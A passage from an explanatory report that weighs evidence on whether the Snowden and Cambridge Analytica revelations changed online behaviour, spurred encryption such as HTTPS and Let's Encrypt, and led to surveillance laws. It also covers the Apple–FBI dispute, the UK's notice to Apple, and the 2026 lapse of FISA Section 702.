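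Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for such a fall on Wikipedia. Penney, a legal scholar, later served as an unpaid expert for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA. He counted the monthly views of the 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles had about 81 million views in total from January 2012 to August 2014.

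To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62, below the midpoint of the scale, but scores varied widely by topic. "Dirty bomb" scored 3.45 and "Nigeria" 2.07, and there is little reason to expect surveillance to put anyone off reading about Nigeria.

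The articles had 2,775,709 views in an average month before June 2013 and 2,249,095 in an average month from then on, a fall of 19%. To allow for any decline already under way, Penney fitted an interrupted time series. The equation is:

views in a month = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

"Time" counts the months from the start of the data. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop that month. The last term lets the slope change at the same point. The error is the variation that the straight lines don't account for.

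| Term | What it measures | All 48 articles | Without the article on Hamas |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Monthly views at the start | 2,352,236 | 2,289,153 |
| β₁ | Monthly trend before June 2013 | +47,038 | +41,421 |
| β₂ | Immediate change in June 2013 | −995,085 | −693,617 |
| β₃ | Change in the monthly trend | −35,518 (not significant) | −67,513 |
| β₁ + β₃ | Monthly trend from June 2013 | +11,520 | −26,092 |

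Compared with views in May 2013, the immediate drop was over 30% for all 48 articles and just under 25% without the Hamas article. Penney had good reason to remove that article, which had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war in Gaza, against an average of 71,912 in the other months. But July 2014 was the second-to-last month of the data, where a single extreme value can tilt the whole trend line after the drop. With the Hamas article included, readership drops and then slowly grows again. The long decline that Penney interprets as a lasting chill appears only when that article is removed.

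Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% in the same month, so the leaks could explain only about 10 percentage points of the 25% fall. Penney also ran his model on groups of articles that he expected surveillance not to affect. The 30 most sensitive terrorism articles lost 26% of their views in June 2013, while 23 articles on domestic security bodies such as the Coast Guard lost 19%, and 34 on infrastructure such as airports and power grids lost 2%.

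The 19% fall is awkward for his argument. He calls it statistically insignificant, but his appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, meaning chance alone would produce a change at least that large about once in a hundred times. His better evidence comes from correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months. After that correction, the drop in the security articles is too small to distinguish from chance, while the terrorism articles still show a drop of about 25%. However, Penney modelled each group separately and did not test whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

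### The government's statistician replies

The US Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to review the study for the Wikimedia case, which ended in February 2023 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he examined the 48 articles one by one. Thirty-five had their busiest month before May 2013, two in May, and eleven after the leaks. Excluding the Hamas article, total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, which sent readers to the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate. When Salzberg moved the model's break from June to May, the results showed a reversal there too. If readers were already drifting away after the bombing, a model that allows only one break, in June, would make the decline look like an effect of the leaks.

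Some of Salzberg's objections are weaker than they look. An article can lose readers suddenly in June even if its best month wasn't May, so his count of when articles peaked does not refute a drop. The model's 95% confidence band shows the uncertainty about the average line, and individual months often fall outside it, so it is weak evidence against the model that only half the monthly totals fall inside.

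Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered the point about timing with a test called leave-one-out cross-validation. It removes one month from the data, fits the model to the rest, measures how badly the model predicts the missing month, and repeats this for every month. A model that puts the break in readership in the right month should make smaller errors. Penney tried March, April, May and June 2013 on several versions of the data, and June did best in 46 of 48 comparisons. In the other two, May did about as well. This is good evidence that readership fell in June rather than directly after Boston. But the test can't show why readership fell, and Penney compared June only with earlier months.

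Summer is one possible reason for the drop in June 2013. Salzberg's graphs show a marked dip in mid-2012, long before the leaks. In Penney's data, three of the 17 months before the break fall between June and August, compared with six of the 15 months after it. If people read less about terrorism in the summer, when students are on holiday, the model would find a drop in June 2013 even without the leaks. Penney sees no reason to expect large seasonal swings in reading about terrorism. But the 15% fall across all of English Wikipedia that month suggests that seasons may matter, and 32 months of data include too few summers to estimate their effect well.

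Another problem is that the statistics site Penney used left out mobile readers, who made up about a third of the total, as The ed17 and Tony1 reported in *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* (2014). Penney mentions this in his court declaration but not in his article. As people switched to phones, the count would have fallen even if they were reading as much as ever, and The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) attributes the general decline in recorded views to this switch. Using the same source, Naik found in *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* that views of articles on the world's most populous countries, which are hardly sensitive topics, had been falling since 2010.

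A gradual move to phones does not easily explain a sudden drop, but it could explain much of the later downward trend. Salzberg applied Penney's model to total Wikipedia views, counted with and without mobile readers. Both counts fell significantly in June 2013, and the trend also changed significantly in one of them. Penney found no significant change in trend for the count that includes mobile readers, so the change must have been in the count without them, which is the one comparable with his 48 articles.

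Salzberg made the opposite mistake by including mobile readers in his later figures but not his earlier ones. He extended the data to November 2018 and found that views had often returned to or passed their early 2013 level, but mobile readers added more than 100,000 views to the Hamas article alone in May 2018. We therefore can't tell from either man's figures how long any effect lasted.

Most likely, some readers did avoid these articles in June 2013, and the effect was closer to 10% than 30%. The evidence for a permanent change is poor.

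### Google searches

Alex Marthews, who runs a digital rights group, and the economist Catherine Tucker studied a similar question in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014). They used Google Trends, which publishes the relative popularity of search terms, to track 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. According to Vice, nearly 6,000 people rated how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of family and friends. The researchers could then compare searches for terms that people had reason to avoid with searches for terms they didn't.

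The estimated effect differs between versions of the study. The first draft reported a fall of about 2.2 percentage points for search terms likely to cause trouble with the government. Penney's 2016 article cites 5% from a 2015 draft. According to Penney's declaration, the published chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017), gives 4%.

Part of the difference is probably due to the units. Google Trends scales each term's popularity from 0 to 100 instead of reporting the number of searches, so a fall of 2.2 points from an average score of 50, for example, would be a fall of 4.4%, not 2.2%. The published version also covers the United States and its 40 largest trading partners instead of eleven countries. The 4% is the final estimate and should take precedence, but the change between drafts shows that the size of the effect depends on the choice of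 countries and method. In every version, searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by a few per cent.

The finding surprised Tucker, who recalls in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that she expected no effect, while Marthews thought there might be one. Priceonomics reported that in the study's first draft, people outside the United States also searched less for terms that might embarrass them in front of a friend, while Americans' searches for those terms did not change significantly. Foreigners may have felt more exposed because PRISM targeted them.

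Google Trends cannot show whether people gave up a search or ran it on another search engine. As with the Wikipedia data, there was also no comparison group of users who had not heard the news. Even so, two research teams studying data from different websites both found that people avoided topics they thought might get them into trouble. Preibusch's results don't contradict this, because not typing a word takes no effort, while using Tor means installing unfamiliar software and accepting slower browsing.

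### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In April 2018, seven in ten online American adults who had heard of the Cambridge Analytica affair told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that they had changed how they used social media in response. These changes included minor steps, such as reviewing privacy settings or uninstalling an app, as well as deleting an account.

Facebook's position in the app stores' download rankings slipped after the story broke in March, then recovered within weeks. Rankings depend on new downloads, so they don't show whether people who keep the app open it less. The company's quarterly results are more informative. In the United States and Canada, 185 million people used Facebook daily in each of the first three quarters of 2018. In Europe, the number fell from 282 million to 278 million over the same period and returned to 282 million by the end of the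 year. Facebook blamed the dip on the EU's new privacy law, which took effect in May.

These totals could hide a real reaction. Someone who cuts their time on Facebook from an hour a day to five minutes still counts as a daily user, and new members can replace those who leave. But a mass departure would have been visible. Pew's polls, which don't rely on the company's figures, also show no such departure, with 68% of American adults using Facebook in January 2018 and 69% in early 2019.

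Pew also asked Facebook users in May and June 2018 what they had done over the past 12 months. Some 54% had adjusted their privacy settings, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. About nine of those 12 months came before the scandal, although news reports at the time took the figures as evidence of a backlash. In a Pew survey published in February 2013, 61% of Facebook users said they had at some point taken a break of several weeks. Many of those who took a break in 2018 were therefore doing something that was already common before the scandal, and most of those who deleted the app could still use Facebook in a browser.

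In Schlackl and colleagues' study, victims' intention to keep using Facebook fell only slightly, and nearly all of those interviewed a year later planned to stay.

### Why people did less than they said

Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behavior the privacy paradox. Some of this gap comes from how behavior is measured. A survey counts anyone who took any step, while Preibusch's data cover only particular steps, most of which few people had ever considered. A third of Americans could have changed a setting somewhere without visibly increasing Tor use.

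Many people who were angry with Facebook kept opening it every day. One proposed explanation is that people care about privacy but feel resigned because they believe they have already lost it. For *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 American adults and found that 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and accepted that they had little. Such people may tell a pollster they are worried but see no point in acting. Before seeing her results, Tucker raised the related possibility that users learned nothing new from the leaks because they already assumed the government could see their searches.

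Resignation fits the weak demand for privacy tools better than it fits the fall in sensitive searches. Someone convinced that the NSA sees everything might well stop looking up dirty bombs, but someone who thought that nothing they did could make a difference would have no reason to stop.

Another explanation is that people stayed because they had no good alternatives. The companies named on the PRISM slides together provided most Americans' email, searches and phones. Leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends who stayed, and the obvious alternatives, Instagram and WhatsApp, belonged to Facebook. But in Schlackl and colleagues' experiment, people who could easily leave an imaginary network became more willing to stay as their anger faded, so being able to leave doesn't guarantee that people will. The explanation would be easier to test if a scandal affected one company in a market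 where people could easily download a similar product.

One explanation is that people value privacy less than they say. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They gave mall shoppers either a $10 gift card that left their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered each shopper the chance to swap. About 52% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, turning down the extra $2. Only about 10% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

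The card shoppers started with would have made little difference if each person placed a fixed value on privacy. Their choices suggest that many people will keep privacy when they already have it but won't pay or make an effort to get it. Scandals mostly reached people who did not have it, and who had to find a tool, change a setting or leave a service to gain any protection. Their protection therefore depended heavily on the defaults that companies chose.

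## Did the Snowden revelations cause encryption to spread?

Few people took up privacy tools after the scandals, but within a few years companies had encrypted most of the web for them. Firefox loaded about 30% of pages over an encrypted connection in late 2013 and 75% in mid-2018. Snowden's disclosures probably made several large companies encrypt sooner than they had planned. But encryption had begun to spread before June 2013, and according to Firefox's figures it spread fastest after 2015, when small websites could get the certificates needed for encryption for free instead of having to buy them.

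### What each kind of encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. How far it hinders surveillance depends on who holds the key.

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. It stops eavesdroppers from reading or altering it and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site, according to *Using Transit Encryption by Default*, a case study by the Washington think tank New America. An agency tapping a cable could see that someone had connected to Wikipedia, but not which article they were reading.

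HTTPS protects data on its way to a website, but the website can still read everything it receives. HTTPS therefore does nothing against a programme like PRISM, which obtained messages from the companies that stored them. It would not have stopped Cambridge Analytica either, because Facebook itself gave Kogan's app access to the data. The same limit applies to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, because the company's computers need the readable text of a question to answer it.

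Encrypting stored data protects what is on a phone or a company's servers. If the company keeps the key, a thief who steals a disk cannot read it, but a court can order the company to unlock the data. If only the owner's passcode unlocks the data, the company cannot comply with such an order.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver have the keys, so the company that carries the messages can give a government the metadata it holds but not the content.

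| Encryption | Who can read the data | What it hinders | What it doesn't hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | The user and the website | Tapping of cables and Wi-Fi | Orders to the website, as in PRISM |
| Stored data, company holds the key | The user and the company | Theft of disks | Orders to the company |
| Stored data, only the user holds the key | The user | Seizure of a locked phone, orders to the company | Spyware on the phone, such as Pegasus |
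| End-to-end | Sender and receiver | Tapping of cables, orders to the company for content | Spyware on either phone, collection of metadata |

None of these would have stopped the bulk phone records programme, which collected only metadata.

### How fast encryption spread

The earliest evidence of a jump comes from Sandvine, which sells traffic-management systems to network operators. Silicon UK's *Encrypted Web Traffic Spiked Since Snowden Leaks* reports Sandvine's figures for the encrypted share of internet traffic. Between 2013 and 2014, it rose from 1.47% to 6.10% in Europe, from 1.80% to 10.37% in Latin America and from 2.29% to 3.80% in North America. The shares are small partly because Sandvine measures data volume, so one unencrypted film outweighs thousands of encrypted emails.

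Silicon UK credited the leaks with spreading encryption, noting that Yahoo, Facebook and Twitter had all encrypted more of their traffic since. But Facebook began making HTTPS the default in November 2012, seven months before the first *Guardian* article. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how much.

Browser makers count pages instead of data, which is closer to what users experience. The Firefox figures below come from the software magazine Increment for 2013 and 2018, from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, for 2015 and 2016, and from ISRG (2025) for 2025. ISRG, the Internet Security Research Group, is a non-profit that gives websites free encryption certificates through its Let's Encrypt project.

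| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Late 2013 | About 30% |
| December 2015 | 38.5% |
| December 2016 | 49.5% |
| Mid-2018 | 75% |
| 2025 | About 80% (close to 95% in the United States) |

The share therefore passed half around the start of 2017. New America gives a much lower starting point, 13% of web traffic in 2014. That figure is hard to reconcile with Firefox's 30% and may measure something else.

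HTTPS use rose more steeply in Google's Chrome browser. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020, with little change since. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic is visits to private addresses, such as a company's internal site or a home router's settings page. Without these visits, HTTPS carried nearly 97% of Chrome page loads on Linux in 2025, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

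The Firefox series above starts after the leaks, so it can't show whether growth sped up in June 2013. The evidence for Snowden's influence is therefore mainly what particular companies and engineers did, and when.

### What companies and engineers did after the leaks

The evidence with the clearest dates comes from Google. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been tapping the private links between the data centres of Google and Yahoo. HTTPS protected an email on its way to Google, but Google then copied it unencrypted between its own data centres. The month before, Google had told the newspaper that it was encrypting these links. It had approved the project in 2012 and accelerated it in June 2013, so the leaks sped up a plan that already existed.

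Google had also moved early on email, making HTTPS the default for Gmail in 2010 after attacks by Chinese hackers. New America argues that Snowden's revelations then forced Google's competitors to follow because they feared for their reputations with customers abroad. The think tank gives a historical account and doesn't measure the effect, but the order of events is consistent with its argument.

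Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?* quotes Ben Wizner, Snowden's lawyer, who thinks officials would privately say the leaks' biggest effect was to make large technology companies "less cooperative". He had an obvious interest in saying so. But the companies did have a new grievance, because they had been handing over data under legal orders and now learned that the government was also taking it without asking them.

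Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards that let computers on the internet exchange data, also reacted. In May 2014 the IETF declared in RFC 7258 that "pervasive monitoring is a technical attack" and that designers of its standards should hinder it where possible. Farrell, Badii and colleagues recall in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that the final discussion took more than 1,000 emails. Most participants agreed with the message, but some objected to making it formal policy.

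Working groups have since cited RFC 7258 to justify further work on privacy. One result is encryption of the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address, which had let network operators see which sites a person visited. Another is that more than 90% of email now travels encrypted between mail servers, compared with less than half in 2013. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote RFC 7258, attributes the encrypted lookups to the leaks. He is more cautious about crediting the leaks for the new version of TLS, the standard behind HTTPS. Engineers started on it in 2014 mainly because researchers had found ways to attack the old one, but the leaks led them to hide more of the opening exchange between browser and site.

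Farzaneh Badii, another contributor to Farrell and colleagues, doubts that all of this work came solely or directly from the leaks. She thinks they mostly helped overcome hesitation about measures that engineers had considered too expensive or unnecessary. Her view matches Google's account of its data centres.

Encryption also spread on phones and in messaging apps. Apple had introduced end-to-end encryption in iMessage in 2011, before the leaks. In September 2014 it announced that it could no longer unlock iPhones running its new software, because the key depended on the owner's passcode. WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of more than a billion users end to end in the spring of 2016, using technology from the messaging app Signal. The leaks may have persuaded Apple and WhatsApp to go further, but the evidence for this is less clear than it is for Google.

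### The foreign customers who mostly stayed

In August 2013, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that PRISM would cost US cloud companies between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He based the lower figure on their losing 10% of the foreign market to competitors and the higher one on their losing 20%. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the damage to the wider industry could reach $180 billion by 2016.

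Castro drew on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. About 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with a US provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one. Some customers did leave. In June 2014, the German government said it would end a contract with the US telecoms company Verizon.

But revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the market, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That makes a mass departure unlikely, and as with Facebook's users, many more customers talked about leaving than left. The rise doesn't prove that the companies lost nothing, because the total includes American customers and sales abroad might have grown faster without the leaks.

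The forecasts could still have influenced companies' decisions about encryption, because companies had to make those decisions in 2013 without knowing how customers would behave. Encryption may also have kept some customers who would otherwise have left, which would make the forecasts look less accurate than they were.

### Causes that had nothing to do with Snowden

Faster computers removed the old objection that HTTPS slowed websites down. Embarrassment about poor security also helped overcome resistance to HTTPS. A free tool called Firesheep, released in 2010, let anyone on a café's Wi-Fi take over other customers' accounts on social networks that did not use HTTPS. New America reports that Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated it at his local coffee shop.

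Small websites still had to obtain a certificate, a digital document confirming that a site belongs to whoever is running it. Certificate authorities sometimes charged hundreds of dollars a year for one, and the owner had to install it and renew it before it expired. EFF considers the price a big barrier and the complexity an even bigger one. The Intercept (2014) reported that advertising was another obstacle, because a page using HTTPS could not include content from sites without it. A publisher might therefore have to change advertising networks before adopting HTTPS.

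Let's Encrypt removed the cost and most of the work of getting certificates by issuing them free and automatically. Its parent body, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), was founded in May 2013, the month before the first Snowden leak, according to ISRG's *About Internet Security Research Group*. The Intercept called the project the product of years of work. The leaks can't have inspired the original plan, but they may have helped the project find sponsors and users after its public announcement in November 2014.

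The certificate authority Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public that December, when HTTPS carried 39% of page loads, according to the Linux Foundation's *Let's Encrypt*. The HTTPS share of Firefox page loads had risen by about four percentage points a year over the previous two years. It rose by 11 points in the next year, then by about 17 points a year from December 2016 to mid-2018. If outrage at the NSA had been the main cause, the fastest growth would probably have come soon after the leaks began in June 2013.

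In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) concedes that Let's Encrypt can't take all the credit for the acceleration. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, whatever the cause. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, turned on HTTPS for all of them in 2014. WordPress did the same for the blogs it hosts in 2016, using Let's Encrypt's certificates. Google announced that its search engine would rank sites with HTTPS higher, and Chrome and Firefox began to label some pages without it as not secure.

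*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), a study of the million most popular websites, supports the practical explanation. In August 2017, 60% of the top 10,000 sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. A site's age made little difference. Among the less popular sites, HTTPS support correlated most clearly with the price of certificates and with whether the hosting company provided encryption free and automatically. These are correlations, and owners who care about security may choose better hosts. But the findings suggest that small businesses encrypted their sites when doing so became easy, regardless of their owners' views on the NSA.

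James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence and an opponent of Snowden, made the boldest claim for his influence. In April 2016 Clapper told journalists that the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He said the estimate came from the NSA, which had compared its earlier forecast with what happened. The agency did not publish its method. With such a comparison, any growth the forecasters failed to foresee is counted as Snowden's effect, and they may well not have foreseen free certificates. Clapper's remark is good evidence that encryption was obstructing the agencies by 2016, but it doesn't reliably show why encryption had spread.

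Snowden probably had a large effect on the biggest companies and the engineers who write internet standards, especially in 2013 and 2014. The spread of HTTPS to millions of smaller sites owed more to price, convenience and pressure from browser makers. No one has a sound estimate of how many years sooner encryption spread because of the leaks.

### A few companies changed the settings for everyone

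Encryption spread mainly through the decisions of a few companies, whatever their reasons. The leaks added at most 15,000 users to Tor, and only briefly. When WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, it protected more than 60,000 times as many people, most of whom only had to install an update.

Encryption that people had to switch on themselves reached far fewer people than encryption that was on by default. New America notes that Gmail users could choose HTTPS for their whole session for years before Google made it the default. Since 2022, Chrome has offered a setting that warns users before they open a site without HTTPS. Google concluded that the risk would persist if the setting stayed optional, and in October 2025 it announced that Chrome would warn everyone by default from October 2026. In its trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

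This helps explain how surveillance scandals can have large effects on technology while barely changing what people do. Fear of losing some customers, or anger among its own engineers, can be enough to make a company act, and its decision then affects everyone who uses the product.

It also explains why some protections never came. Farrell thinks internet engineers did a much poorer job of countering commercial data collection than of countering the NSA. He observes that they were less annoyed by the legal but invasive practices of the companies that employ many of them. Google and Facebook lost little by encrypting traffic, because they could still read their users' data and use it to sell advertising. End-to-end encryption removes that access, and both companies at first offered it only as an option in their Allo and Messenger apps.

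Governments, meanwhile, could undo a protection for millions of people by putting pressure on a single company.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but didn't know the passcode, and the phone might have erased its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this safeguard and let the FBI try passcodes rapidly by computer.

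Apple refused to write the software. The FBI said its request concerned one phone, which had belonged to a dead terrorist. Apple argued that the software would work on other phones too, and that once it existed, courts would order the company to use it in other cases. Both could be right, because they disagreed partly about whether a judge should consider only the current case or also the cases likely to follow.

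Polls that winter were inconclusive. Pew found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Reuters and Ipsos found that 46% agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the order and 35% disagreed. Wording probably explains much of the gap. Pew mentioned both the phone's importance to the FBI's investigation and Apple's worry about other users' security, while Reuters and Ipsos described Apple's fears about hackers and future government demands. In March, CBS News and *The New York Times* found that 50% favored unlocking the phone and 45% opposed it.

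Distrust of bulk surveillance did not turn into general support for encryption that police cannot break. Less than three years after the Snowden leaks, about half the public sided with the FBI against a company protecting its customers' data. People could, without contradiction, disapprove of the NSA collecting everyone's phone records and support a search of one attacker's phone under a public court order.

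The courts never settled the question. In late March the government dropped the case because an outside party had found a way into the phone.

### The UK's secret order to Apple

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The law forbids the company to discuss the notice. Apple had argued with the FBI in an open letter, but it could not confirm that it had a dispute with the British government.

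The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to a customer's iCloud backups, photos and notes and can hand the contents to police. With the setting on, only the customer's devices hold those keys. Apple keeps the keys for iCloud mail, contacts and calendars either way.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
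| January 2025 | The government serves a first notice, which reportedly applies to users worldwide |
| 24 February 2025 | Apple announces that it is withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in the UK |
| October 2025 | The *Financial Times* reports a second notice, for British users only; the tribunal dismisses Apple's first challenge because circumstances have changed |
| August 2026 | The press reports a new challenge by Apple |
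| 19 November 2026 | The tribunal confirms publicly that the government has given Apple a notice |
| First half of 2027 | Planned hearing on whether the notice is lawful |

Most of these dates come from *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* by Privacy International, a campaign group that is suing the government over the notices. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, dates the second notice to July instead. Reuters also reports that the government dropped the first notice after months of negotiation with the Trump administration. American officials had objected that a British order could expose Americans' data, and Trump compared it to something you hear about in China.

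For almost two years ministers would neither confirm nor deny any of this, telling the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, that even admitting the notice existed would harm national security. Three judges rejected that argument in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press about the notice, and the government had also allowed Apple to brief the US administration, according to Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*. Anyone with a passing interest already knew the notice existed. But the judges agreed that publishing its full contents would damage national security, so its exact terms remain secret.

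After the ruling, the government openly defended the notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise entry to a criminal's home or car and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson added that Apple had long helped the police and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

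Apple has no key to an account with Advanced Data Protection turned on, so it could read such accounts only by redesigning or withdrawing the service. Privacy International argues that any such weakness would attract hackers and encourage other governments to demand the same access. Apple said in September 2025 that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would.

Apple withdrew the setting instead. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), published by the digital privacy community anoni.net, reports that on 21 November new users in the UK still could not turn it on. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline. Customers elsewhere can still use it. Many British customers will notice no change, because the setting was off by default.

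The hearing in 2027 will consider whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. If the government wins on both points, a company could lawfully offer British customers encryption it cannot undo only as long as ministers did not object. The judges must also decide how much of the argument the public may hear.

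## Did the scandals lead to laws that limit surveillance?

Congress ended the bulk phone records programme in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it. Few of the other laws that followed the scandals reduced what security agencies may collect. Britain, France and Germany passed laws authorising surveillance their agencies were already carrying out. The European Union's strict new privacy rules apply to companies, not intelligence services.

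A surveillance law can limit what agencies collect, authorise that collection, or require agencies and companies to disclose more about it. Many laws do more than one of these, so a law that campaigners call a reform can contain similar clauses to one they call a snoopers' charter.

### The 1978 law

In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but it did not decide the rules for spying on foreign powers. The Church Committee then showed how much the agencies had exploited that freedom. The Ford administration sent Congress a bill in March 1976, while the committee was still at work, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978.

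The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required the government to seek approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before wiretapping anyone in the United States for foreign intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone line or place to be monitored. The act also restricted what agencies could do with the information and set up oversight by Congress.

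The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 limited surveillance by requiring a special court's approval for national security wiretaps in the United States. Presidents had been ordering such wiretaps on their own authority. The law also gave the agencies a lawful way to wiretap in secret, which they had lacked. The court hears only the government's side, and this helps explain how it could later approve the collection of nearly everyone's phone records.

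### The end of the bulk phone records programme

Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire on 1 June 2015. On 7 May a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not permit the phone records programme. Many members of Congress wanted the FBI to keep Section 215 for ordinary investigations, which required a new law. The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, tried to extend the section unchanged and failed. The section lapsed for a day, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act.

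The USA FREEDOM Act banned bulk collection. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to request the records of a particular number. It could then obtain the records of numbers in contact with that one, and of numbers in contact with those, but no further. If each number had 100 contacts, the second step would reach 10,000 numbers, while the original programme could reach a million with a third step.

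The NSA suspended even the smaller programme in early 2019, after phone companies had sent the agency records it had no authority to receive, and the legal power expired in March 2020. PCLOB, the oversight board, reported that year that the smaller programme had cost about $100 million and led to one new investigation. The board thought the original programme had achieved very little too, so Congress was giving up something the agencies hardly needed. This success is therefore a poor guide to what Congress would do with a programme the agencies valued.

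### What the transparency reports reveal

The companies on the PRISM slides wanted to show how few customers the secret orders affected, but the orders barred them from speaking about it. Google, Microsoft and others asked the surveillance court for permission to publish numbers. In January 2014 the Justice Department let them publish ranges, and the USA FREEDOM Act wrote the ranges into law. A company can, for example, report different kinds of requests separately in ranges of 1,000 or give a single total in ranges of 250. A company that reports "0 to 249" does not reveal whether it received any requests. Twitter sued to publish more exact figures and lost on appeal in 2023.

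Snowden's leaks also led to a requirement that the government publish surveillance statistics, which let Americans see roughly how much the surveillance has grown. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. That is about three times the 117,675 PRISM targets that EFF cited for April 2013, although the two counts may not use the same method.

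### Section 702 after 2013

Congress kept Section 702, the law behind PRISM. It passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date, and each renewal has set a new one. Congress has generally made its amendments to the law during these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The first renewal after Snowden's leaks came in January 2018 and ran for six years. Donald Trump, who signed it, called the section one of the nation's most effective tools, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

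Since then, the debate has mostly been about the Americans' messages that this surveillance sweeps up, which the FBI can search without a warrant. In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead wrote the FBI's own approval procedures into law and renewed the section for two years. The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Some of the drop after 2022 must be due to the FBI's own rules, which existed before Congress made them binding.

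Section 702 came up for renewal again on 20 April 2026. Five-year and 18-month extensions both failed because privacy-minded Republicans voted against their leaders. At the end of April Congress passed a second stopgap, for 45 days, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had been running federal mortgage policy, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI), and Democratic support collapsed. Some Republicans were also uneasy, including their Senate leader, John Thune, who said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026). Both chambers voted down further extensions, and on 12 June the section lapsed for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the day before.

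The surveillance continued anyway. The court had approved a year's collection in March, and existing approvals remain valid until they expire, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply. Some commentators have suggested that they might now refuse, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the court rejected a similar argument in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired. After 17 March 2027, the government would generally need a separate court order, with probable cause, for each target. It could hardly obtain several hundred thousand such orders a year, so if Congress does nothing, surveillance will fall much more than it did when the phone records programme ended.

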